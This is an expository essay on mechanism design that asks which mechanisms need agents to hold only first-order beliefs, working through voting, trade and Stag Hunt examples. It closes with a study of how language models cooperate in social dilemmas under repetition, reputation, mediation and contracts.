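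Suppose agent 1 ranks three outcomes b, a, c and agent 2 ranks them c, a, b. Each agent gets utility 1 from its favourite and 0 from its least favourite, while a is worth x to agent 1 and y to agent 2. Outcomes b and c both give a total utility of 1, so a is best exactly when x + y is greater than 1. If x is 0.3, the best outcome changes when y rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the same holds with x and y swapped. A mechanism that always maximised total utility would therefore need an outcome that depends on both agents' strength of preference while their rankings stay fixed, which the theorem rules out. On a rich domain, no strategically simple mechanism always maximises total utility, although some may come closer than others.

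### Delegation mechanisms

Börgers and Li call a strategically simple mechanism type 1 if the same agent is the local dictator for every combination of rankings, and type 2 otherwise. Every type 1 mechanism is equivalent to what they call a delegation mechanism. One agent, the delegate, picks from the designer's menu of dominant-strategy mechanisms, and the other agents then play the one it picked. The delegate needs a first-order belief to choose well, but the others need no beliefs because they have dominant strategies.

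The equivalence holds because the delegate always dictates. If another agent had two undominated strategies for the same ranking, both would lead to the same outcome in every situation. The definition of a mechanism excludes such duplicates, so every agent other than the delegate has a single undominated strategy for each ranking, which must be dominant.

Li gives the example of a committee whose chairperson selects two options for a majority vote. Suppose the chair values c at 1, b at 0.6 and a at 0, and does not vote. If the majority prefers c to b with probability p, a vote between those two has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4p for the chair. A vote between c and a has an expected value of q, the probability that the majority prefers c to a. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.75, the chair should leave b off the ballot, since the vote between c and a is worth 0.75 and the vote between c and b is worth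 0.68. The majority probably prefers b to c but cannot vote for b. "Dictator" is a misleading name for someone who can lose the vote, but the chair does control the agenda, and a designer can limit that control only by restricting which pairs the chair may select.

The remaining choices are limited too. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may have any ranking and at least three outcomes are possible, the only voting rules with dominant strategies are dictatorships. To keep dominant strategies, a delegate that leaves three or more options open must therefore let one other voter choose among them. If it leaves two, the others can use majority voting or a generalised form of it.

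### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Börgers and Li show that every strategically simple mechanism for bilateral trade is equivalent to one in which one trader proposes a price and the other accepts or rejects it. The proposer, who can be either the buyer or the seller, chooses from a set of prices fixed by the designer or refuses to trade. The result assumes that both sides can always refuse to trade, that no price equals a trader's value, and that the designer allows for all attitudes to risk and all first-order beliefs. The price cap has this form, and so does a posted price, where the proposer can name only one price.

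Type 2 mechanisms do not exist here. To see why, suppose the seller alone decided for one pair of values and the buyer alone for another. Börgers and Li show that the seller would have to decide when its cost and the buyer's value are both high, and the buyer when both are low. A high-cost seller and a low-value buyer would never trade, while a low-cost seller and a high-value buyer would always trade at one fixed price. That price would have to be high enough for the high-cost seller and low enough for the low-value buyer, so these two could also gain by trading at it. Some of their undominated strategies would lead them to do so, which contradicts the claim that they never trade.

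A designer can therefore choose which side proposes and which prices are available, but not much else. Any rule that lets both sides influence the price, such as splitting the difference between two offers, makes higher-order beliefs matter again. The proposer will also sometimes hold out for a better price and lose a trade that would have benefited both sides.

In settings with money, mechanisms that need at most first-order beliefs can still earn the designer more than the best dominant-strategy mechanism. Börgers and Li cite work by Chen and Li and by Yamashita and Zhu on such cases.

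### A vote that treats both voters alike

Delegation gives one agent a special role, which may be unacceptable if the agents act for owners with equal rights. With two voters and three options, no delegation mechanism or mechanism with dominant strategies treats the voters equally. Börgers and Li found that one type 2 mechanism, which they call mechanism A, treats them equally.

Option a is the default. Each voter can vote for a, or cast a strong or weak vote for b or c. One voter chooses the row and the other the column.

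| | Default a | Weak b | Strong b | Weak c | Strong c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default a | a | a | a | a | a |
| Weak b | a | b | b | b | c |
| Strong b | a | b | b | b | a |
| Weak c | a | b | b | c | c |
| Strong c | a | c | a | c | c |

Strong and weak votes work as in the earlier voting example, but both voters can now cast either kind for b or c. The table stays the same when its rows and columns are swapped, so the voters are interchangeable. The rules still treat the options unequally, since a is the default and b wins when both votes are weak.

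Voters with five of the six possible rankings have a dominant strategy. Those who rank a first vote for a. If one voter casts a strong vote for b and the other a strong vote for c, the outcome is a. A voter with the ranking bac therefore casts a strong vote for b, because it prefers a to c, and a voter with the ranking cab casts a strong vote for c, because it prefers a to b. A voter with the ranking bca casts a weak vote for b, because it prefers c to a.

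That leaves the ranking cba. Such a voter should vote for c, but whether strongly or weakly depends on the other voter. Let its utilities be 1 for c, 0.6 for b and 0 for a. As for agent 2 in the earlier example, voting strongly gains 0.4 against a weak vote for b (c instead of b), loses 0.6 against a strong vote for b (a instead of b), and otherwise makes no difference. A strong vote for c therefore pays if

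0.4 × P(weak b) > 0.6 × P(strong b),

that is, if a weak vote for b is more than 1.5 times as likely as a strong one. Only bca voters cast weak votes for b and only bac voters cast strong ones, so the cba voter can again read both probabilities from its first-order belief. If it considers all six rankings equally likely, it should cast a weak vote.

Either voter might have the ranking cba, so either might be the local dictator. If both have that ranking, they get c however strongly they vote, and neither has to guess what the other will do.

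The mechanism selects compromises that a dictatorship would not. If one voter has the ranking bac and the other cab, two strong votes give a, which is both voters' second choice. The sum of utilities is then higher than under a dictatorship if the voters' utilities for a add up to more than 1. If the rankings are cab and bca, the result is c, whereas a dictatorship by the second voter would give b, the first voter's worst outcome.

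But unlike a dictatorship, the vote can select an option when both voters prefer another. Suppose a cba voter casts a strong vote for c, and the other voter has the ranking bac. The result is a, although both prefer b. This loss can be larger than Börgers and Li suggest. They consider it small because a voter takes this risk only if b is worth little more to it than a. But the voter above values b at 0.6 and will still exaggerate if it thinks that bca is twice as likely as bac. The other voter, who took no such risk, may lose almost everything.

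Börgers and Li compare mechanism A with a dictatorship numerically, using a uniform distribution over utility functions and beliefs. They find that mechanism A gives a higher sum of utilities and a better result for the worse-off voter on average. A simplified calculation assumes that all six rankings are equally likely, that the voters believe this, and that the utility of each voter's middle option is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The expected sum of utilities is then 1.514 under mechanism A, compared with 1.5 under a dictatorship, and the worse-off voter's expected utility is 0.546 instead of 0.5. About 3 percent of the time, the voters end up with a even though both prefer b. With these numbers, the case for mechanism A rests much more on equal treatment than on total welfare, and other assumptions about the voters could reverse the comparison.

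For two voters and three options, the only type 2 mechanisms are mechanism A and the table from the earlier voting example, apart from versions that rename the voters or options. Little is known beyond this setting, and Börgers and Li leave larger votes as an open question. They also find type 2 mechanisms more complicated for the agents than delegation.

### What else a designer could demand

Strategic simplicity is one of several standards a designer could adopt. The standards differ in how much reasoning they require of agents and in what they let the designer achieve.

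| Standard | What an agent has to work out | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious strategy-proofness | That the worst result of the right strategy is no worse than the best result of departing from it | Many dominant-strategy mechanisms, such as the sealed-bid second-price auction |
| Dominant strategies | That one strategy is best in every case, comparing case by case | In unrestricted voting over three or more outcomes, everything except dictatorship |
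| Strategic simplicity | What the others probably want, and which strategies are dominated for them | Outcomes that respond to several agents' strength of preference at once |
| Level-k implementation | A best response to an assumed starting behaviour, or to others who reason from it | Any guarantee if agents start from a different assumption |
| Robustness to all beliefs | A strategy that remains an equilibrium choice whatever anybody believes | Outcomes that depend on beliefs |
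| Bayesian equilibrium | How the others' private information is distributed, and how they act on it | Confidence that inexperienced agents will play as predicted |

Obvious strategy-proofness, which Li introduced in 2017, is the most cautious of these. It requires that, at the first point where an agent could depart from the recommended strategy, the worst outcome of continuing is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. An ascending auction meets this standard. A bidder who values the object at $40 and sees a price of $30 gets nothing by quitting and cannot lose money by staying in until the price reaches $40. A sealed-bid second-price auction fails the standard because a truthful bid may lose, while a higher bid may win at a profit if the other bids are low.

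Li reports an experiment in which people followed dominant strategies more often when those strategies were obviously dominant. Four people shared out four prizes in random order. When they took turns to pick from what was left, 93 percent of the games ended as dominant strategies predict, compared with 64 percent when they submitted ranked lists to the same procedure. An agent can also verify an obviously dominant strategy from a partial description of the rules. In the United States government's 2017 auction to buy back broadcasting rights, television stations could see that they should stay in until the offered price fell below their value, without checking the complicated software that set the offers.

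Yet an obviously dominant strategy can be hard to find. If White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, but even strong players miss it. *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* (Pycia and Troyan, 2023) therefore limits how far ahead agents can plan. Its strictest standard requires the right action to be safe whatever the agent itself does later. Posted prices meet this standard, but ascending auctions do not, because a bidder has to look one step ahead.

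This work casts doubt on Börgers and Li's approach, because people who fail to recognise dominant strategies seem unlikely to work out which strategies are dominated for somebody else. Börgers and Li reply that the two standards concern different kinds of simplicity, and that theirs only requires a choice that a designer can explain to the agents. However, Li's evidence on whether explanations work is discouraging. The programme that matches American medical graduates to jobs prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference, which is almost always best for them, but 17 percent said in a survey that they had not done so. An Israeli matching programme for psychology students offered a lecture on why honesty was the best strategy, and some participants still ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one.

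Level-k implementation assumes that agents reason a limited number of steps about each other, like the theory-of-mind agents described earlier, starting from an assumed behaviour called the anchor. Börgers and Li discuss *Level-k Mechanism Design* by de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, in which the designer does not know the agents' levels and wants the same outcome for every combination of them. Agents then gain nothing by thinking beyond level 2, much as in a strategically simple mechanism. However, this approach requires the designer to know the anchor and the agents to share a common prior, meaning the same initial probabilities for everyone's private information. Strategic simplicity requires neither, and it allows any forecast in which the other agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, so it is more permissive about behaviour in most games.

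Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, ask for outcomes that do not depend on any assumption about beliefs of any order. If agents know their own objectives and report only those, honest reporting must then be a dominant strategy. An agent might be certain of any combination of the others' objectives, so honesty has to be best against every combination of honest reports, and these cover all the reports that the others can make. Börgers and Li relax the requirement by letting outcomes depend on first-order beliefs but not on higher-order ones. Each agent can then work out what to do, but a designer who does not know the agents' first-order beliefs still cannot predict the outcome.

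Ordinary Bayesian equilibrium leaves the designer the most freedom and requires the most of agents. As Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, point out, each agent has to know how the others' private information is distributed and correctly forecast their strategies. (This Li is Jiangtao Li, Börgers's co-author, and not Shengwu Li, who proposed obvious strategy-proofness.)

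Recent theoretical work looks for standards between these. *Scoring Auctions with Coarse Beliefs* studies government purchases in which two suppliers each offer a price and a quality, and the buyer uses a formula to turn each offer into a score. Each supplier can learn only a limited number of averages about its rival's possible costs. The paper asks when a supplier has a bid that is best under every belief consistent with those averages, assuming the rival also gathers and uses information intelligently. Such a bid exists exactly when the distribution of costs doesn't affect which types of supplier beat which others, and two well-chosen averages are then enough. Only some of the scoring formulas in use meet this condition. The standard requires less knowledge of what others want than strategic simplicity does, but more confidence in how they will play, because it relies on equilibrium.

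Feffer and Tokarski study families of mechanisms rather than single ones, since agents may face hundreds of versions of the same problem. In their model, a supplier that understands one linear scoring auction can apply the same reasoning when the buyer changes the weight on price, but not if the score depends on how the supplier's price compares with the lowest competing price. A designer who often adjusts the rules may care more about whether agents can reuse their reasoning than about how hard any one version is to learn.

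### When a confusing mechanism serves the designer better

Li and Dworczak dispute the idea behind all these standards, that a designer who faces unsophisticated agents should keep the mechanism simple. They call a mechanism simple if each agent can rule out all but one of its strategies, given what the agents can be trusted to work out. In any other mechanism, some agents are confused and the designer cannot predict what they will do. But a designer who cares only about the result does not need to predict their choices if every possible result is good enough.

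Their main example is a platform that arranges a trade between two traders, each of whom can buy or sell one unit of an asset. The asset is worth 0 or 2/3 to trader A and 1/3 or 1 to trader B. The value pairs (0, 1/3) and (2/3, 1) each have probability 2/5, and the other two pairs each have probability 1/10. The buyer pays the platform a fee of 1/3 on top of the price.

In the best obviously strategy-proof mechanism, the platform asks A whether it will sell at 0. If A refuses, the platform asks B whether it will sell at 1/3, and if B refuses too, there is no trade. A sells if its value is 0, and B sells if its value is 1/3, so a trade takes place unless the values are 2/3 and 1. The platform earns 1/3 in three cases out of five, or 1/5 on average.

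The platform can add one more step. If both refuse, it asks A whether it will sell at 2/3. Trader A with a value of 0 then no longer has an obvious choice. It gets 0 by accepting the first offer. If it refuses, it may later sell at 2/3 for a gain of 2/3, or it may have to buy from B and lose 2/3. A trade takes place whatever A decides, so the platform always earns 1/3.

This is a good argument against insisting on obvious strategy-proofness, but not against Börgers and Li's standard. The longer mechanism is simple by that standard, because trader B has a dominant strategy and the confused trader A needs only a belief about B's value. With the probabilities above, A should assign probability 0.8 to B's value being 1/3. Refusing is then worth 0.8 × (−2/3) + 0.2 × (2/3) = −0.4, so A should accept.

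The same is true of Li and Dworczak's voting example, in which the designer wants to protect the worse-off of two voters. The best obviously strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship. The designer does better by letting one voter choose among the menus {a}, {b} and {a, c} and letting the other pick from it. Only a first voter who ranks c above b and b above a is confused, and the designer does better whichever menu that voter chooses. But this is a delegation mechanism, and the confused voter only has to estimate how likely the other is to prefer c to a.

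The general result behind these examples applies to any standard of simplicity. If a mechanism is simple for all types of agents but one, and making it simple for that type too would require changing what happens to the others, then for some aims the designer does better to leave that type confused. Li and Dworczak mention strategically simple mechanisms as a special case of their framework, so the objection could apply to those mechanisms too, though neither worked example shows this.

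The objection has limits. In the trading example, the extra profit depends on exposing a trader to a loss. If every strategy a trader might reasonably choose has to be at least as good as staying away, no mechanism is guaranteed to earn the platform more than the simple one. Li and Dworczak also show that, under standard assumptions about bidders' values, no confusing mechanism is guaranteed to earn the seller of a single object more revenue than the best simple auction.

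A weaker advantage is more common but less attractive. Letting bidders in an ascending auction jump to a higher bid never lowers the seller's revenue, and raises it if some bidder makes the mistake of jumping, so the seller gains only at that bidder's expense. Li and Dworczak judge mechanisms only by the designer's expected payoff, so their argument is less persuasive for a designer who is also responsible for the agents' losses or who needs to know in advance what the agents will do.

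### Why second-order beliefs are hard to contain

If first-order beliefs are too restrictive, a natural compromise is to let second-order beliefs matter but nothing higher. Börgers and Li describe a small vote that shows how hard this is to arrange. Three voters take turns, each removing one of four options, and the remaining option wins.

The third voter removes the worse of the two remaining options and needs no beliefs. The second seems to need only a belief about the third voter's preferences, and the first seems to need only beliefs about the other two voters' preferences and about the second voter's belief. Second-order beliefs would then be the highest order needed.

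This leaves out what the second voter can learn from the first. Suppose the first voter removes d, and the second voter values c at 1, b at 0.6 and a at 0. The second voter's choice is like the chair's. It can remove a, which leaves b and c, or remove b in the hope that the third voter prefers c to a. If it thinks the third voter prefers c to b with probability 0.2, removing b is better only if it thinks the third voter prefers c to a with probability above 0.68.

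Suppose the second voter initially assigns probability 0.5 to the third voter preferring c to a. It also thinks the first voter knows something about the third, and would remove d with probability 0.9 if the third preferred c to a, but only 0.3 otherwise. After seeing the first voter remove d, it should raise its estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, assuming its other estimate does not change. It should now remove b. If it had considered the first voter uninformed, it would have stayed at 0.5 and removed a.

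The second voter's choice therefore depends on how it thinks the first voter's beliefs are related to the third voter's preferences, which is a second-order belief. The first voter has to anticipate this choice, so it needs a third-order belief after all. Börgers and Li leave the general problem for future research. Delegation mechanisms avoid it because the agents who move after the delegate have dominant strategies, so nothing they learn from the delegate's choice would change what they do.

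## Changing a coordination game so that first-order beliefs suffice

In the Stag Hunt, two agents that hunt stag together get 1 each, a lone stag hunter gets −1.2, and a hare hunter always gets 0. The game fails Börgers and Li's test even if both agents know these payoffs. Neither action is weakly dominated, so knowing the payoffs doesn't rule out any forecast of the partner's choice. But hunting stag is best only if the partner hunts stag with a probability of at least 6/11.

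The theorem about local dictators does not strictly apply here, because a hare hunter is indifferent to what its partner does and the payoffs are known. But a designer can still use the four steps of the test to check changes to the game.

### Letting one agent move first

Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees that choice before choosing. Agent 2's best reply then depends only on its own objective. If agent 1 hunted stag, agent 2 gets 1 by hunting stag and 0 by hunting hare; if agent 1 hunted hare, agent 2 gets −1.2 by hunting stag and 0 by hunting hare. Matching agent 1 is therefore a dominant strategy. If agent 1 is certain that agent 2 avoids dominated strategies, it can predict this, so it hunts stag. The game is now a delegation mechanism, with agent 1 as the delegate.

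Agent 1 may not know agent 2's objective. If it thinks agent 2 either has the payoffs above or always hunts hare, it should hunt stag when the probability that agent 2 has those payoffs is above 6/11. The threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to agent 2's objective, so evidence about that objective can be enough for agent 1 to decide. Such evidence is not enough in the simultaneous game, because even a partner known to prefer a joint stag hunt might hunt hare. Agent 1 still bears all the risk, so a designer who can choose the order of moves should usually let the agent with the better-known objective go second.

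Dafoe and colleagues suggest that hard-to-reverse actions like agent 1's may be the most accessible form of commitment, because an agent can take them without anyone else's consent. Such actions are more common where one participant is large or conspicuous enough to shift everyone's expectations, such as the anchor tenant of a property development.

An announcement is weaker than an action because it doesn't bind agent 1, which can say "stag", hunt hare and get 0 whatever agent 2 does. No other strategy dominates this one, because every strategy that might earn more also risks a loss. Agent 2 therefore can't rule it out by considering agent 1's objective and rationality, so the game with announcements still fails the test. Announcements may work well in practice, but only because agent 2 expects agent 1 to mean what it says.

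An agent can also commit by giving up an option. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a process they call disarmament, in which agents take turns giving up actions, each verifying the other's last step before taking the next. One step is enough in the Stag Hunt, because agent 2 should hunt stag once it has verified that agent 1 can no longer hunt hare. Larger games may need many steps, ordered so that no agent ever has a reason to stop partway. Finding out whether disarmament can succeed in a given game is computationally hard in general.

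All this depends on agent 2 seeing what agent 1 has done. Suppose agent 2 misses the move with probability 0.1 and then has to choose blind. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 wants to match, its decision doesn't change, because hunting stag is still worth at least 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78, even if agent 2 always hunts hare when it sees nothing. But agent 2 no longer has a dominant strategy, since its best blind choice depends on what agent 1 did. To hunt stag blind, agent 2 has to be confident that agent 1 knew what agent 2 wanted and expected it to respond sensibly, which is a second-order belief. The game therefore fails the test again, though less badly than the electronic mail game, where no number of confirmations was enough.

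### Guaranteeing one agent against loss

If the agents have to move at the same time, a designer can change the payoffs instead. Suppose someone promises agent 1 a payment of 1.2 if it hunts stag alone.

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 hunts hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Stag now weakly dominates hare for agent 1. Agent 2 has no guarantee and could still lose 1.2. But if it is certain that agent 1 avoids dominated strategies, it expects agent 1 to hunt stag, so it hunts stag too. The game passes the test, and the guarantor never has to pay.

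If the promise is exactly 1.2, agent 1 is indifferent between its two actions when it is sure its partner will hunt hare. A promise of 1.3 makes stag strictly better whatever the partner does, and the guarantor still pays nothing as long as both agents hunt stag.

A partial guarantee is less useful. If the promise is only 0.6, agent 1 loses 0.6 by hunting stag alone, so it needs to be 37.5 percent confident in its partner instead of 55 percent. This may well be enough to get the agents to cooperate. But agent 1 still does better by hunting hare if its partner does, so its choice depends on a forecast of what its partner will do. The payoffs do not determine that forecast, so agent 2 cannot use them to predict agent 1's choice.

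Guarantees also have a disadvantage compared with public first moves when agent 2's objective is uncertain. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that agent 2 wants to match and a 30 percent chance that it always hunts hare. With a guarantee of 1.3, agent 1 hunts stag regardless, and the guarantor pays 0.39 on average. If the chance that agent 2 wants to match were only 20 percent, agent 1 would still hunt stag, usually alone, whereas a first mover without a guarantee would choose hare because the stag hunt would probably fail. A full guarantee means agent 1 does not need to form a belief about agent 2, but it also removes agent 1's reason to use any information it has about agent 2.

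Agent 2 can itself be the guarantor. If it promises to pay 1.3 to agent 1 whenever agent 1 hunts stag alone, agent 1 has the same protection without outside money. If agent 2 always preferred hare, it would not make this promise, so the offer is also evidence about agent 2's objective.

### Three agents that must all take part

Suppose three agents get 1 each if they all hunt stag, and a stag hunter loses 1.2 if anyone stays away. Promising 1.3 to agent 1 is no longer enough, because agents 2 and 3 can both count on agent 1 but still face the original Stag Hunt with each other.

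If agent 2 gets a narrower guarantee, which pays 1.3 if agent 1 joins and agent 3 does not, the game fails the test because agent 3 needs second-order certainty. Agent 2 is safe as long as agent 1 joins, and it can be certain that agent 1 will join because agent 1 has a dominant strategy. Agent 3 has no guarantee, so it needs to predict both of the others. It can predict agent 1 as agent 2 does, but to predict agent 2, it has to be certain that agent 2 is certain that agent 1 avoids dominated strategies.

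The designer can remove the problem by protecting agent 2 no matter which agent stays away. Agents 1 and 2 then both have dominant strategies, and agent 3 only has to be certain that neither will play a dominated strategy. This wider guarantee costs more than the narrower one only if agent 1 stays away, which would go against agent 1's dominant strategy. If agent 3 stays away, the guarantor owes 2.6 under either guarantee. The designer therefore has little reason to choose the narrower guarantee here.

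The choice is harder if the designer can only pay agents a fee for joining that doesn't depend on who else joins. Suppose also that if only two agents join, they lose 0.6 each, while an agent that joins alone loses 1.2 as before. The table shows three sets of fees that lead everyone to join. Each positive fee has to be slightly higher than shown to break ties.

| Fees for agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total | What the agents need to be certain of |
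|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.6, 0 | 1.8 | Agent 3 needs second-order certainty about agent 1's rationality |
| 1.2, 1.2, 0 | 2.4 | Agent 3 needs first-order certainty that agents 1 and 2 are rational |
| 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 3.6 | Nothing |

With the cheapest fees, agent 2 joins because it expects agent 1 to join, in which case it would lose at most 0.6 before its fee. Raising its fee to 1.2 makes joining its dominant strategy. This adds 0.6 to the total cost, bringing it to 2.4, and makes second-order certainty unnecessary. Paying another 1.2 would make beliefs unnecessary altogether, but it is not worthwhile because the total of 3.6 would exceed the 3 that the agents together gain from joining. Fees of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.6 also cost 2.4 and require only first-order certainty, and they treat agents 2 and 3 alike.

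With any of these fees, the game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone joins. A designer who requires only a unique equilibrium would choose the cheapest set and might not notice that it relies on agent 3's beliefs about agent 2's beliefs. With more agents, the same approach produces a longer chain, in which each agent needs one more order of certainty than the previous agent.

Economists call this approach divide and conquer. Two well-known treatments are Ilya Segal's *Coordination and Discrimination in Contracting with Externalities* (2003) and Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004). As both titles suggest, the approach can give identical agents unequal terms, which may be hard to justify when the agents act for different owners. Drawing lots for the guarantees would at least give every agent the same chance of getting one. Contingent guarantees are also easier to defend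 than fees, because they change nobody's payoff if everyone joins.

### Mediators, contracts and public signals

A mediator can choose for agents so that they don't have to predict each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mediators that publish in advance what they will do for each possible number of agents that delegate to them. In the Stag Hunt, an obvious plan is for the mediator to hunt stag for both agents if both delegate, and to hunt hare for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then weakly dominates hunting hare, since it earns 1 if the partner delegates and 0 otherwise.

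But this mediator leaves the agents with a new coordination problem, because each does best to match its partner's choice between delegating and hunting stag independently. If the partner hunts stag independently, an agent that delegates gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by hunting stag too. If the partner delegates, an agent that hunts stag independently gets −1.2. The new problem is milder than the old one, because delegating is better if the partner delegates with a probability above 5/16 and otherwise hunts stag independently.

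Delegating to a mediator works better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating is weakly dominant if the mediator cooperates when both agents delegate and defects for an agent that delegates alone. This is because cooperating independently is never an agent's best choice, whereas hunting stag independently sometimes is. To make delegating weakly dominant in the Stag Hunt, the mediator can observe what an independent partner does and match it, or the designer can forbid agents to hunt stag unless they delegate.

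A binding contract changes what agents get from each action. In a proof, Tewolde and colleagues use a contract under which every agent that plays its agreed part collects a fixed sum from each of the others. If the sum is 1.3 in the Stag Hunt, the payments cancel out when both agents hunt stag, and each gets 1 as before. If only one hunts stag, it ends up with 0.1 and its partner loses 1.3. Hunting stag is therefore strictly dominant for both agents, and all the money comes from the agents.

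The contract takes effect only if both agents sign it, so they also have to decide whether to sign. If the payoffs are known, the game as a whole passes the test. An agent that refuses to sign and then hunts hare gets 0 for certain. If it instead signs, then hunts stag if the contract takes effect and hare if it does not, it never does worse and may earn 1. Refusing and hunting hare is therefore weakly dominated, so a partner that refuses must be planning to hunt stag anyway. This means an agent can sign and hunt stag whether or not its partner signs. The reasoning fails if the partner might always prefer hare, since such a partner would refuse too.

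A public signal, such as a sign that lights up with the word "stag", does not change the payoffs. Even if the lit sign is common knowledge, hunting hare is still undominated and the game still fails the test. The signal helps only if the agents share a convention about how to respond and each expects the other to follow it. Dafoe and colleagues describe such conventions as self-enforcing patterns of belief. These conventions can be very reliable, as traffic lights show, but a designer who depends on one needs evidence that the agents have learned it.

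The changes discussed so far differ both in the beliefs they still require and in who or what has to be reliable.

| Change to the Stag Hunt | What agents still have to believe | Who or what must be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Public first move | Agent 1 needs a belief about whether agent 2 wants to match | Whatever shows agent 1's move to agent 2 |
| Guarantee for agent 1 | Agent 2 must be certain that agent 1 avoids dominated strategies | The guarantor, who must be able and willing to pay |
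| Mediator that matches an independent partner | Nothing about each other | The mediator, which must observe choices and keep to its published plan |
| Contract that both have signed | Nothing about each other | Whoever observes the actions and enforces the payments |
| Public signal | Each must expect the other to follow the signal | The source, which must show both agents the same thing |

Mediators and contracts reduce the need for beliefs the most, but they also require the most from a third party. A designer who cannot provide a trustworthy third party may do better by having one agent move first, where the others can see it.

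Software agents can also let each other read their code. Conitzer and Oesterheld begin with a program that cooperates only if the other agent's program is identical to it. Two agents that both use this program are in equilibrium, but even a small difference in their code prevents cooperation. The people who choose the programs therefore face the original coordination problem themselves, because they have to choose exactly the same text.

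They also describe a more robust program by Oesterheld, which cooperates with 1 percent probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. Against a partner that always hunts hare, an agent using this program would hunt stag 1 percent of the time and lose 0.012 on average. Against a copy of itself, it would always hunt stag and get 1. If the partner must be one of these two, using the program is better than hunting hare once the chance of meeting a copy exceeds about 1.2 percent. Strictly speaking, the game still fails the test, but an agent now needs very little confidence in its partner, although it must trust that the published code is the code that runs.

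Some of these changes help only when the agents' interests coincide. Tewolde and colleagues exclude announcements, public first moves and shared recommendations from their comparison because, they argue, none can resolve a social dilemma, a game in which self-interest leads agents away from an outcome they would all prefer. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is best whatever an agent has heard or seen, but it is too strong for their Trust Game, in which an investor decides whether to invest and a recipient decides whether to share the returns. If the recipient could publicly commit to sharing, the investor would get 10 by investing and 6 by holding back, so it would invest. Both would then get 10, instead of the 4 each gets when neither cooperates.

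### How language models handle these mechanisms

In a 2026 ICML paper, Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without its reasoning mode. The models played four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Trust Game, a three-player public goods game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers can gain by undercutting each other. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, tried every combination of models as partners and collected over 50,000 decisions.

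They compared play without any mechanism to play under four kinds of mechanism. With repetition, the same agents had an 80 percent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, agents met new partners each round and could see the partners' recent history, and in one version they could also see the histories of those partners' earlier partners. For mediation and contracting, each model proposed a design and the group chose one by approval voting, because agents choosing for themselves among several similar mediators or contracts would face a severe coordination problem.

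In the table, a score of 0 means the models did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated. The researchers also ran a Stag Hunt, in which the models could apparently get at most 5 points each by hunting stag together. The normalised scores don't include the Stag Hunt results.

| Mechanism | Average score in four social dilemmas | Average points in the Stag Hunt |
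|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 3.67 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' histories | 0.227 | 4.89 |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.321 | 4.96 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 4.79 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 4.71 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 4.33 |

The differences in the social dilemmas are large, and existing theory did not predict them. The paper proves that mediation, contracting, repetition and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, given a high enough chance of further rounds where these matter. But bad equilibria are still possible. If every agent defects and rejects any contract, none would gain by acting differently on its own.

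The scores may suggest that mechanisms work better when they require fewer beliefs. A well-designed contract gives agents a dominant strategy once they have signed it, while under repetition and reputation they must still predict how others will react to their behaviour. The models' written reasoning partly fits this interpretation. Under reputation, 58 percent of it mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism. However, for mediation and contracting, the analysis covered only the final decision, so it would have missed any uncertainty the models expressed while proposing designs or voting.

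The study did not isolate the effect of the order of belief that agents needed, and some of its results do not fit the interpretation. In the Stag Hunt, the ranking of the mechanisms is almost reversed. Both kinds of reputation did very well, perhaps because an agent in that game has no temptation to exploit a partner and only needs some evidence that the partner hunts stag. Contracting helped least, although a suitable contract would make stag dominant and so make beliefs about the partner unnecessary. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged only 3.53 points with contracts, compared with 3.25 and 3.56 respectively without any mechanism, while the other models averaged at least 4.5. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

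The results for mediation do not fit either. Suppose that the mediator cooperates when everyone delegates and otherwise plays the non-cooperative equilibrium action for those who do. Delegating is then a dominant strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game. In the Trust Game, the investor also has to be certain that the recipient avoids dominated strategies, and in the Traveler's Dilemma each seller needs second-order certainty. On the scale used above, the average payoffs with mediation were 0.83 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.47 in the public goods game, 0.81 in the Trust Game and 0.67 in the Traveler's Dilemma. The public goods game scored lowest even though a good mediator makes beliefs unnecessary in it. That game has three players, and some models tended to propose mediators that did not work in it, so other difficulties may have outweighed any effect of beliefs.

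In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde proposes instead that agents cope better with mechanisms whose effect on their choices is easy to see. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's history before using it. This would explain why the models did worse when shown more history. Such legibility may also be part of the aim of strategic simplicity, but it is separate from the order of beliefs a mechanism requires, and the experiment cannot distinguish their effects.

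Tewolde also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each kind of mechanism, so the ranking might change with other versions. The voting procedure may explain some of the success of mediation and contracting, and reputation may have done worse because the agents had no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Each combination of models played only three times, which makes the averages more informative than the results for particular pairs.

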